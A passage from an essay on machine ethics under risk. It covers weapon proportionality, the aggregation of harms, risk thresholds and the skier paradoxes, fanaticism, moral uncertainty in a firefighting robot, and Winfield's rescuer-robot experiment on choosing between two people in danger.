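The laws of war also include a rule of proportionality. Commanders may not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Zając (2023) divides the judgement into three steps: estimating the harm to civilians, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive.

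As Zając describes it, the law of war permits an attack unless the harm is clearly out of proportion to the military advantage, so an attack may go ahead in close cases. This is close to the reverse of the gross disproportion test in British safety law, which requires a precaution unless its cost is clearly out of proportion to the risk it would reduce. The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that ethics instead requires soldiers to hold back unless the attack is clearly proportionate.

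Even critics of autonomous weapons mostly accept that software can estimate the harm, because predicting what a bomb will do to a building is largely physics. The dispute is over the other two steps. Zając proposes that commanders set a "price tag" in advance, the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed for destroying, say, a tank in a particular sector, and revise it every few days. The weapon would then estimate the civilian deaths from a strike and not fire if they exceeded the maximum.

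Daniele Amoroso, who has written on autonomous weapons and international law, objects that this trivialises the judgement by making it purely a matter of quantity. Another critic, Louise Doswald-Beck, says nobody can state how many civilians a factory is worth. Zając replies that an exact figure is unnecessary, because reasonable people can agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one usually is not.

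That reply answers the claim that no limit can be justified, but it doesn't help a commander decide which number from 1 to 99 to give the weapon. A fixed limit also goes out of date. Zając allows that a weapon might fail to recognise an abandoned tank, whose destruction would justify very little harm. He concedes that machines will not be able to make the full judgement in the foreseeable future. He proposes that people make it beforehand and the machine apply their answer.

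### Many small losses and one large one

The cost-benefit rule adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. At HSE's 2003 prices, 4,456 minor injuries equal one death, so a robot that applied these prices without further limits would let one person die to spare 4,457 others a bruise. The problem of aggregation is whether such sums are legitimate.

On the road, the small loss is usually time. Suppose that slowing down beside parked vehicles would add a minute to every driverless-car trip and prevent one death in 21 million trips. The delays would total 40 years, roughly what a middle-aged pedestrian has left to live, so slowing down would take up about as much time as it saved.

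They are not equal in value, because a delayed passenger is still alive and can read or talk during the extra minute. If people would pay 20 dollars to avoid an hour's delay, a minute is worth about 33 cents and the delays cost 7 million dollars in total. If a death is valued at 10 million dollars, the fleet should slow down. But if the slowdown prevented only one death in 40 million trips, the delays would cost over 13 million dollars. The cars should then keep their speed unless k is above 1, because on this approach enough lost minutes always outweigh a life.

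In *Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that it can be right to let one person die to spare enough people a mild headache. He points out that a lower national speed limit would save lives, yet few people think a country is obliged to adopt one. The benefit of the higher limit is mostly convenience for a great many drivers.

Norcross also argues in small steps. One death seems less bad than a very large number of slightly lesser injuries, such as severe disabilities. Each of those seems less bad than a larger number of slightly less serious injuries, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step, and that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, has to accept that some number of headaches is worse than a death. To avoid that conclusion, one must reject a step or the assumption that links them. Neither is easy,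 although many people find the conclusion harder to believe than any of the premises.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up many people's small losses to outweigh one person's large loss. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour to run. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. He holds that a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and he tests it by comparing individuals' objections one at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong, because nobody suffers all the viewers' disappointment combined.

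The example of Jones isolates the question of addition better than the speed limit does, because one identifiable person bears all of the serious harm. Drivers share the risks of a higher speed limit but also benefit from it, so each might accept it for the time it saves. Scanlon can therefore resist Norcross's use of the speed limit without accepting that the viewers' enjoyment adds up. Pedestrians who never travel by car are harder to fit into this reply, since they bear the risk and save no time.

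A strict ban on adding up harms also has implausible results. If no number of lesser harms could ever outweigh a greater one, a robot would have to save one person's life rather than save a thousand people from losing both legs. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a rule between always adding up harms and never doing so. A person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it, so the loss of both legs counts against a death but the loss of a few minutes does not. A robot following this rule would add up the claims that count and satisfy the greater total.

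Voorhoeve tests whether a weaker claim is close enough in strength to a stronger one by asking whether a person could permissibly put the weaker claim first if it were her own. She may refuse to lose her legs to save a stranger's life, so losing legs is relevant to a death, but she may not let him die to avoid a minute's delay, so the delay is irrelevant. This test provides a reason for the boundary, although people will disagree about where it falls for harms such as a broken wrist.

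With more than two options, the rule has the odd effect that a robot's choice can change when an option it would not have chosen is removed. Suppose a death has a strength of 100, a lost hand 30 and a broken finger 10, and a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. A robot can save one person from death, five from losing a hand, or a hundred from breaking a finger. The fingers are too weak to count against the death, but the hands do count, and their total is 150, so the robot saves the hands. Now suppose an ambulance reaches the dying person first. The fingers are strong enough to count against the hands, and their total is 1,000, so the robot saves the fingers instead of the hands.

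The allowance for small differences in risk went wrong in the same way when roadworks closed a route the robot was not using. Voorhoeve accepts this feature and argues that it is reasonable, because a claim's relevance depends on what it competes against. The argument is coherent, but the feature makes the robot's behaviour harder to predict and test, because a designer cannot work out its choices by comparing options in pairs.

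A designer who wants to use Voorhoeve's rule for the driverless fleet also has to decide when to measure the claims. Suppose each trip endangers one pedestrian. Before anyone is hurt, that pedestrian has a claim to avoid a 1-in-21-million chance of death, worth about 48 cents at 10 million dollars a life. The passenger's minute is worth 33 cents, so the two claims are close and both count. If the designer instead considers the one person in 21 million trips who will die, the passengers' minutes are irrelevant, and they would be irrelevant even if the slowdown saved only one life in 21 billion trips.

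If the designer measures claims by the final outcome, the robot could again never leave its garage. If 100,000 shareholders own the delivery company, cancelling the run costs each of them ten cents. A bruise is much worse than losing ten cents, so the robot cancels if the shareholders' losses may not be added together. To avoid this, the designer must discount the passer-by's claim because the chance of a bruise is only one in a million.

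## When a risk is too small to act on

A theory with absolute priorities cannot simply discount a harm by its probability, because a millionth of an infinite weight is, loosely speaking, still infinite. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such theories face a problem when harms are only probable. They can forbid every act that might do the harm, only acts certain to do it, or acts whose probability of doing it exceeds some threshold in between.

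A moral theory that forbids every act that might do harm is absurdly demanding. Kant held that people must always keep their promises. If that duty also ruled out any act that might break a promise, every act would be wrong, because anyone might have made a promise years ago and forgotten it, and whatever she does now has some chance of breaking it. The delivery robot that cancels every run because it might bruise someone is following the same kind of rule.

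If an absolute prohibition covered only acts that are certain to do the harm, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. Under such a rule, a court with an absolute ban on punishing the innocent could still convict a defendant who was 99% likely to be innocent, if enough good would come of it.

Goods can have absolute priority too. Huemer discusses Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. A donor who agrees might have to choose between an art school and a poverty charity. If any chance of a new masterpiece is enough to give the school priority, she must fund it however many poor people the charity would help. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if trained and paid to try, so art could absorb all charitable money. If she requires certainty, the special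 value of masterpieces will never affect her decision, because no school can guarantee one.

The remaining possibility is a risk threshold, a probability below which a decision-maker ignores a possible harm. In Huemer's version, a harm below the threshold loses its absolute priority but can still be weighed against other considerations. A threshold avoids both extremes, but Huemer argues that it leads to paradox.

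### The two skiers

The standard example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. A skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save them only by killing the skier. The marksman cannot tell whether the skier is doing it on purpose or is unaware of the danger. Under the moral theory in question, he should shoot if it is on purpose, but he must never kill someone who is unaware of the danger.

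Suppose the theory requires 95% certainty of guilt. The marksman is 96% sure that the skier is guilty, so he may shoot. A second skier is heading down another path towards another ten people. The marksman is 96% sure that he is guilty too, and one skier's guilt has no bearing on the other's. He may therefore shoot either of them. But the probability that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, which is below the required certainty, so the theory forbids shooting both.

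The marksman might reply that he is making two decisions, each within the limit. But suppose he could hit both skiers with one bullet. That single shot carries the whole 8% risk of killing someone innocent, so the theory forbids it. The theory therefore allows him to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

Huemer bases the paradox on a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not a person does the other, then doing both is right. The "whether or not" condition excludes acts that interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, but cutting both might set it off. The marksman's shots do not interfere in this way, because neither changes the chance that the other skier is innocent.

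### Limits for each person and each choice

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that constraints protect individuals, so the limit should apply to each person separately. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being shot while innocent, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This view also explains why criminal courts are permissible even though they are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, since any one innocent person faces only a small risk.

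But two separate risks to the same person can add up to more than the limit, and then the paradox returns. In Huemer's main objection, a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it would take. The limit in this case is a 10% risk of wrongly killing any one person.

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian.
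- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that all of them are civilians, and otherwise all are combatants.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians.

Shooting the brother is the only option the limit rules out. Destroying a city is certain to kill a million civilians, but the limit allows it because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A delivery company could use the same loophole by spreading a predictable number of injuries across a population large enough to keep each person's risk below the limit.

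A threshold also looks arbitrary, because it is unclear why we should require 95% certainty of guilt and not 94% or 96%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, a man has a ticket for a big game but thinks there is a 50% chance he promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. The outcomes below run from best to worst, assuming that keeping a promise outranks any amount of enjoyment.

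| Outcome | Chance of doing at least this well by painting | Chance of doing at least this well by going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a promise | 50% | 0% |
| Enjoys the game, having promised nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Paints, having promised nothing | 100% | 50% |
| Breaks a promise | 100% | 100% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level, so he should paint. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching the second level, compared with 49% for painting, so painting no longer dominates. The 50% threshold therefore follows from comparing these chances and doesn't have to be chosen separately.

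That threshold is lax for serious harms. Tarsney agrees that a judge should still worry if the defendant is 49% likely to be innocent. He presents stochastic dominance as a minimum requirement that other principles may add to. But anyone who adds a stricter limit for killing than for breaking promises has to justify that figure, and so faces the charge of arbitrariness again.

Tarsney deals with accumulation by judging each choice separately. If each skier is 30% likely to be innocent, the risk of shooting either one is within his threshold, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 51%, which exceeds it. Tarsney would let the marksman shoot both, even with one bullet, as long as the marksman could also have shot them individually, because the single shot then carries out two choices. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, he has one choice, and the 51% risk rules it out. Tarsney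 admits that this is very counterintuitive, since whether the same shot is permissible depends on whether the marksman could have fired two separate shots instead.

Tarsney argues that anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions has to accept something at least as awkward. Suppose a woman may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people. Then a thousand people may each do the same, and it seems that one woman may do it a thousand times, by pressing either a thousand separate buttons or one master button with the same effect. The chance that she kills at least one innocent person is then about 99.996%. It hardly seems to matter if the separate buttons are removed and only the master button is left, if she is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people, or if she knows their names. But anyone who accepts every step has to let her knowingly kill ten innocent people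 to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step to reject is the removal of the separate buttons.

A designer who writes one program for a whole fleet can, in effect, press only the master button. So on Tarsney's view she must consider the fleet's total risk, while a user deciding about one run doesn't have to.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees with the critics of fixed thresholds. A series of risks that are each below the threshold can add up to a risk that the threshold forbids in a single act. Fixed thresholds also fail when every option exceeds them. If the only choices are a 10% and a 20% risk of killing an innocent person, a 5% threshold forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk.

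Lee-Stronach proves that two kinds of rules that compare the available options avoid these problems. One gives avoiding wrong lexical priority over doing good. The other puts an upper limit on the value of the good, so that no amount of it can justify an act that is certain to be wrong. Lee-Stronach defends both by arguing that a benefit's value can depend on how someone brought it about. If a society secures its happiness by torturing a child, that happiness may do little or nothing to justify the torture.

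This shows that absolute prohibitions can be consistent under risk, but lexical priority would still forbid the delivery robot from leaving its garage. The upper limit is more practical. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives can be worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%.

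An upper limit can still give different answers for one act and for many. Suppose a delivery is worth 0.01 on that scale and carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, which counts for −0.001. That delivery is worth making on its own. A million deliveries together are worth at most 100, but they kill one person on average, which counts for −1,000. A robot would make every delivery if it judged each one separately, but would refuse the whole programme if it judged them together. A robot that kept a running total would stop partway through, when one more delivery added too little value to justify the same small risk.

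### A million runs

Suppose the delivery robot ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000. The one-in-a-million chance of an injury is below that on every run, so the robot never slows down or takes a detour because of it. If the company makes a million independent runs, the chance of at least one injury is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

After five million runs, the chance of at least one injury is over 99%. A robot that ignores the risk on each run is therefore ignoring an injury that the company should expect.

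The company could instead limit the total risk. To keep the chance of any injury over a million runs below 1%, the risk per run would have to be below about 1 in 100 million. But a firm making only 10,000 runs could use robots a hundred times as dangerous, and a large firm could meet the limit on paper by splitting itself into a hundred small ones.

Huemer raises the same difficulty for courts. Suppose the limit on the total risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 1 in 100,000. This is far stricter than any real standard of proof, yet if each conviction carried that much risk, the total would pass 1% after about a thousand convictions. Counting each jury's risks separately doesn't help much. If the limit were 5%, a new jury would need 95% certainty of guilt, but a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of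 innocence would need about 99%.

Huemer's own solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight. If a certain violation has weight W, a probability p of that violation has weight p × W. This is the same multiplication that produces the break-even probability in a cost-benefit test, and dividing a risk into smaller ones does not reduce its total weight. A million runs that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of injury weigh as much as one certain injury, whether the company assesses them singly or together. The drawback is that enough good can justify any violation, but Huemer thinks rights can still have so much weight that only extreme circumstances outweigh them.

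The finite weight also has a practical advantage for a fleet. The risk in a single run amounts to a twentieth of a cent, too little to justify an engineer's time, but over a million runs it adds up to 500 dollars. A software change that removed the risk for 200 dollars would therefore be worth making, but a robot that ignored the risk on each run would never flag the problem.

A real machine still needs a cut-off below which it ignores a risk. It cannot compute every remote possibility, and a car that braked for every unlikely hazard would be useless. Engineers can choose the cut-off by working out how much harm the ignored risks would cause over the life of the fleet.

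### The user's decision or the designer's

Whether to assess a risk over one run or a million depends partly on whose decision the robot is making. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. As long as machines are not morally responsible for what they do, they act on behalf of people. The robot could be acting for its user, who would otherwise have made this particular choice, or for a designer or regulator, who sets the behavior of many robots.

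If someone sends out a robot every day for 50 years, it makes about 18,000 runs. At a one-in-a-million risk of injury per run, the chance that it ever injures anyone is less than 2%, and its owner might reasonably ignore the risk. A company whose robots make a million runs at the same risk has a 63% chance of injuring at least one person.

The designers' and the user's perspectives also differ over gambles. In the rescue-centre example, a user might well prefer saving one person for certain to a 50% chance of saving three. Over a thousand such emergencies, the gamble would save about 1,500 people, and the chance that it would save fewer than 1,000 is almost zero. Thoma argues that a machine acting for its designers should therefore follow expected value in each choice. If it acts for its user, it should be as cautious as the user is, or at least let the user choose how cautious it should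 be.

Thoma considers two arguments for the user's perspective. The first is that if users are the only people who can plausibly be held responsible for the harm a machine does, it seems unfair to blame them for choices that they did not control and that make sense only across a whole fleet. The second is that reasonable people weigh moral considerations differently, so perhaps companies should let each user adjust the ethics settings instead of imposing one view on everybody.

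Adjustable settings can leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who point out that each car owner might choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer everyone to choose a more altruistic one. Owners then have their own reasons to accept a common setting, and acting for users may lead to much the same program as acting for designers. Thoma thinks risk is different, because a cautious choice that is reasonable for one user can produce predictably worse results across the fleet.

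That is hard to reconcile with the common view that users and designers share responsibility for what a machine does. The machine cannot both take a risk, as its designer would, and avoid it, as its user would, so one of them would share the blame for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

For risks to bystanders, the designer's perspective seems better. A user who prefers certainty can reasonably have her investment software set up that way, because the money is hers. But a pedestrian did not choose the robot or its settings, and her safety depends on how all the robots on her street behave.

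### Risks that would need explaining

Some philosophers want to keep both absolute priorities and a threshold. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* starts with a friend who has a headache. Driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. If lives have lexical priority over headaches, nobody may make that drive, however many headaches it would relieve. Lee-Stronach's earlier *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) defended lexical priority with tools from decision theory, including ignoring risks below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 5 million, the drive is allowed.

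Smith shows that whether a risk falls below this threshold depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the painkillers are in a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of which are deadly. The chance of handing the friend a deadly pill is 1 in a million, well above the threshold, so handing over a pill is forbidden. But if each deadly pill counts as a separate outcome, each outcome has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold. All ten are then ignored, and handing over a pill becomes permissible.

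The obvious fix, grouping outcomes that are equally bad, fails when the outcomes differ in severity. Suppose that one deadly pill would kill one person, another two, another three and so on. These outcomes have to be listed separately, and all ten are then ignored as too improbable. The rule would forbid handing over a pill when each deadly pill kills one person but permit it when most of them kill more.

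Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible is worse still. Each of the 10 million pills then has its own outcome, and every outcome falls below the threshold, so nothing is left to calculate with. As Smith describes it, Lee-Stronach's remedy is to drop an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely outcome of the same act. At least one outcome then always remains, but dividing the outcomes differently can still change the verdict.

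This problem arises directly in a robot's software, because engineers have to decide what counts as one outcome. They could list "hits a pedestrian" once, or separately for each pedestrian, each second of the journey or each part of the bumper. With a fixed threshold, a sufficiently detailed model could make a dangerous journey look safe by splitting the risk into outcomes that each fall below the threshold.

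Smith proposes using abnormality instead of probability to decide which risks are negligible. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a recently serviced car killed someone on a short trip, there would have to be some explanation, such as tampered brakes or someone running out in front of the car. If a person took a pill at random from a pile and it was deadly, no special explanation would be needed, because the deadly pill was one of those in the pile. Smith therefore lets people ignore the risk of the drive but never the risk of the pill, even if only one pill in a billion is deadly. Probabilities still determine how much weight to give the outcomes that can't be ignored.

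Dividing an outcome into smaller ones does not make it more abnormal. In another of Smith's examples, someone without protective clothing spends an hour in a quarantine facility and has an 80% chance of catching a disease. For an average second, the chance is only about 1 in 4,500. A rule that ignores probabilities below some threshold could dismiss every second in turn, and so dismiss the whole risk. But catching the disease in any particular second would be perfectly normal, so on Smith's account no second can be dismissed.

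Smith acknowledges that an outcome can be abnormal and still quite probable, but leaves a full treatment for later. This is a serious problem for a fleet. On his account, "at least one of these things happens" is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal thing on the list. If a fatal accident on one run is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is at least one fatal accident in a million runs, even if its probability is 63%. Adding more runs therefore never turns a negligible risk into a serious one, which avoids the paradox of the two skiers but lets the company ignore a death that will probably happen.

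Smith allows a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and his theory permits people to ignore abnormal risks but doesn't require it. A company that already knows its fleet's accident rate has little excuse for ignoring them. Using abnormality to decide which risks to ignore may also lead engineers to the wrong priorities. If a camera misreads one image in a billion at random, the error needs no special explanation, so under Smith's theory engineers could never ignore it. They might be permitted to ignore a brake failure, even if it were far more likely, because it would need explaining.

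The philosopher Barrington prefers rounding small risks to ignoring them. In one simple version, a robot rounds every risk to the nearest multiple of 1 in 100,000. It rounds 4 in a million down to zero, as a threshold would, but 6 in a million up to 10 in a million. Across many runs with different risks, some of the errors cancel out, whereas a threshold can only make the total look smaller. But if every run carries the same one-in-a-million risk, this method rounds them all to zero, and the fleet's injury is again left out of the total. To include it, the company would have to add up the risks before rounding.

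### Enormous stakes

Weighting every harm by its probability solves the accumulation problem, but it lets very improbable disasters dominate a decision. Suppose someone claims that a delivery worth 10,000 dollars has a one in 10^15 chance of leading to the destruction of a civilisation, and values that loss at 10^20 dollars. The expected loss is 100,000 dollars, so under this rule the robot should cancel the delivery. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities with any confidence, so whoever supplies the figure can determine what the robot does.

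The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a fanatical decision rule as one that would give up any guaranteed good, however great, for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize. Such a rule would also accept a guaranteed loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible one. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can be.

Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities would stop this, but it has the problems already described: the threshold is arbitrary, the verdicts depend on how one divides the outcomes, and the ignored risks add up. It can also make a robot indifferent to improvements that have no downside. If two routes are identical except that one is safer in a one-in-a-billion emergency, a robot that ignores the emergency has no reason to take the safer route. More refined versions of the rule are still vulnerable to "money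 pumps", sequences of trades that each look acceptable but leave the agent worse off than it could have been.

Bounded values set a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. A limit makes sense for money, since a second billion dollars means less to its owner than the first, but it is harder to defend for lives, because saving one person does not make the next person's life worth less. A limit also makes a robot extremely cautious when an outcome is already close to the maximum. If saving lives can be worth at most 100 and a planned rescue would be worth 99.5, the robot would not accept a 1% relative reduction in its chance of success, even to save a billion more people. Near the lower limit, the robot becomes reckless. If harm is capped at −100 and the robot faces a certain disaster worth −99, it would prefer a gamble with a 98% chance of the worst possible outcome and a 2% chance of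 no harm, because the gamble's expected value is −98.

Accepting fanaticism avoids these problems, and there is a simple argument for a weak form of it. Suppose a robot can either give medicine to one person chosen at random from a million, or try a method that has a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them slightly better medicine. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being helped either way, but the second option would help them more. If the robot should do what is better for everyone, it should choose the second option, even though doing so will almost certainly help nobody. The same reasoning works for any larger number of people.

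This argument does not establish full fanaticism. A rule that maximised average welfare could be consistent with it without being fanatical, as long as there was a limit to how well or badly one person's life could go. There are also strong arguments against fanaticism. A fully fanatical agent must prefer some gambles to every one of their possible results. The classic illustration is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, for a prize that starts at 2 dollars and doubles with each extra toss. The expected prize is infinite but every actual prize is finite, so a player who valued only expected money would always want to swap her winnings for another game. Fanatical agents will also sometimes pay to avoid information, or make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than another series would have.

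All of these responses have serious drawbacks, but the designers of a delivery robot don't need a complete answer. They can restrict its calculations to harms for which they have evidence, such as collisions and falls, and leave claims about remote catastrophes to people who can examine them. This restriction is less arbitrary than a numerical threshold, but it would fail if there were not yet any evidence of a real catastrophic risk.

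### A theory held with 1% confidence

A moral theory that an agent considers very unlikely to be true can determine the agent's decision, just as a very unlikely outcome can. Some philosophers think an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right should score each action under every theory, multiply each score by its credence (degree of confidence) in that theory, and add up the results.

FROBO, an imaginary firefighting robot, shows what can go wrong. It has 1% credence in a theory that attaches enormous stakes to its choice, and its two options come out at −100.99 and −11.98. These scores would produce those totals:

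| | Theory held with 99% credence | Theory held with 1% credence | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Option B | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

FROBO chooses option B, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favours option A. The unlikely theory contributes 100 of the 100.99 points against A.

FROBO's creators prefer a median rule. The robot lines up an option's scores from lowest to highest, gives each score a share of the line equal to its credence in the theory behind that score, and takes the score at the midpoint. With the figures above, the medians are −1 for option A and −2 for option B, so the robot chooses A. It would still choose A if the unlikely theory's stakes were a thousand times higher.

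However, using the median means ignoring large stakes even when they deserve attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with 49% credence that the members of an animal species matter morally. She can act in a way that would benefit one human very slightly and harm the animals massively. With only two theories, the median matches whichever has more than half the credence, so using it would lead her to go ahead. That seems reckless, because the action has nearly an even chance of being a moral atrocity.

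Adding up scores has a different weakness, because it assumes that −10,000 under one theory and −1 under another are on the same scale. Many moral theories do not come with numbers, and a theory could gain influence just because a programmer wrote its scores in larger units. Ted Lockhart, who wrote an early book on moral uncertainty, proposed rescaling the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options in each decision is equal under every theory. For FROBO, the two theories would then disagree by equal amounts, and the one with 99% credence would prevail. But a theory under which almost nothing is at stake would get the same gap as one under which thousands of lives are at stake. Rescaling each decision separately can also lead the agent to make a series of choices that is worse, under every theory it takes seriously, than another available series.

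## Choosing when only one person or group can be saved

FROBO was unsure which moral theory to follow. Even a firefighting robot that was certain of its moral theory would face a dilemma if smoke had trapped people in two rooms and it had time to reach only one. It would have a duty to rescue the people in each room. It could fulfil either duty but not both, and if it did nothing it would fulfil neither.

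If Ann is in one room, Ben is in the other, and the robot is equally likely to reach either, they have equal claims to be rescued. The numbers differ if one room holds five people and the other holds one, and the chances of success differ if the robot has a 90% chance of reaching one room and a 30% chance of reaching the other. A real fire could easily combine these differences, with the larger group behind thicker smoke and so harder to reach.

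### One robot and two stand-ins

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested the case of equal claims with real robots. A small rescuer robot tried to keep other robots, which stood in for people, out of a hole. The arena measured 220 by 180 cm, and the hole was a virtual square with 60 cm sides. A tracking system gave the rescuer the position and direction of every robot. The stand-ins could not detect the hole. They drove straight ahead and turned aside only when their infrared sensors detected an obstacle, such as the rescuer.

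Every half second, the rescuer's software started from scratch, simulating about 30 places the rescuer could drive to and predicting what would happen to the rescuer and the stand-ins over the next ten seconds. A place scored better the closer it was to the rescuer's goal. If the simulation showed a stand-in heading into the hole, places nearer to that stand-in also scored better, and this counted for more than closeness to the goal.

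When the rescuer was alone, it steered round the hole every time. With one stand-in, it made the rescue every time and then went on to its goal. In the third trial, two stand-ins started at equal distances from the hole. A blog post by Winfield (2014), also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that over 33 runs of this trial the rescuer saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

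According to Winfield, the rescuer had enough time to save one stand-in in each of those 14 runs. The videos showed it starting towards one, detecting the danger to the other almost immediately, and turning. It lost so much time to this dithering, as he calls it, that both stand-ins reached the hole.

Winfield and colleagues had the rescuer choose afresh constantly so that new predictions could correct errors in old ones, since the stand-ins did not drive in perfectly straight lines and the simulation did not match the real robots exactly. But each new choice also ignored that the rescuer had already set out for one stand-in. When two rescues score almost the same, a slight wobble can reverse their order, so the rescuer may keep turning between them and save nobody, even though each turn follows correctly from the latest scores. The scores also took both stand-ins into account at once, which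 may have favoured places between them. The paper describes one failed run as an attempt to rescue both at once.

The successes came from small random differences in where and when the robots started. If the simulation showed danger to one stand-in first, the rescuer was in effect already committed to saving it by the time the second danger appeared.

Over the 33 runs, the rescuer saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. A robot that always went for the stand-in on its left, and never reconsidered, would have saved at least 33, provided it could always reach the one it chose. So even an arbitrary rule would probably have saved more than no rule. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is a fair point about which stand-in to save, but engineers are still responsible for making sure the robot carries out its choice.

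### Sticking to a choice

The usual engineering remedy is to keep the first choice unless another becomes better by a set margin. If V(current) is the expected value of continuing with the present rescue and V(other) is the expected value of changing to the other one, the robot changes only if

V(other) − V(current) > m,

where m is the margin. A thermostat does something similar to keep the boiler from switching on and off around the chosen temperature.

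Suppose the robot is on its way to Ann, with an 80% chance of saving her, while its estimate for Ben varies between 78% and 83%. Without a margin, it turns round whenever Ben's figure passes 80%. It carries on towards Ann if Ben's chance must be ten percentage points higher before it switches. If a beam then falls across Ann's doorway and cuts her chance to 20%, the robot goes to Ben. The margin has to be larger than the ordinary errors in the estimates, but not so large that the robot persists with a hopeless rescue.

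A margin also favours whoever the robot chose first. If its camera detects people in light clothing sooner, it will choose them first more often, and the margin will make it more likely to stay with them. The robot should therefore briefly gather evidence and apply a proper rule before it sets out. It also has to drop the commitment once the rescue is complete. Winfield's robot saved both stand-ins only in runs where it turned to the second as soon as the first was safe.

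Even with a margin, no robot can be certain of choosing in time. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) proves a limit on all such decisions using the old puzzle of an ass that starves between two bales of hay. One bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the ass starts at some point x from 0 to 1. If x is 0 or 1, the ass is already at a bale and stays there. Lamport assumes that physical processes are continuous, so a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in where the ass is at any later time. As x goes from 0 to 1, the ass's position at that time must therefore pass through every value in between. So for any deadline, some starting points leave the ass still between the bales.

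The same reasoning applies to the robot. If we gradually change a fire from one where the robot clearly goes to Ann into one where it clearly goes to Ben, then in some of the fires in between, the robot will run out of time before it reaches either of them.

The argument still applies if the robot has the rule "if undecided, go left", because it then has to decide whether it is undecided. Random noise does not help either. Random vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but Lamport points out that if the ball lands there by accident, they are as likely to keep it up as to knock it off.

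The limit matters much less in practice than this suggests. It affects computers when an outside signal arrives just as the processor is checking for one, and a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may be left at 2.5. Designers allow extra time for this, because in a well-designed circuit the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially over time. If it halved every nanosecond (an invented figure), it would be less than one in a billion billion after 60 nanoseconds. Lamport's limit therefore cannot plausibly explain 14 failures in 33 runs. Winfield's robot chose a direction every half second but did not keep to its choice.

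Slowing down can also provide the extra time. In another of Lamport's examples, a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can slow down and stop before he hits it, then take as long as he likes to decide which side to pass it on. The firefighting robot gains nothing by stopping, because the fire keeps spreading.

### Why the numbers might not count

When claims are equal, a random choice seems fair, provided the robot sticks to it. A commenter on Winfield's post quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots faced with two equally bad outcomes pick one at random and act without further hesitation.

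Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, would leave the choice to chance even if there were five people in one room and one in the other, which most people would not do. In his example, a supply of medicine can save either five people who each need a fifth of it or one man, David, who needs all of it. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person a 50% chance of survival. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

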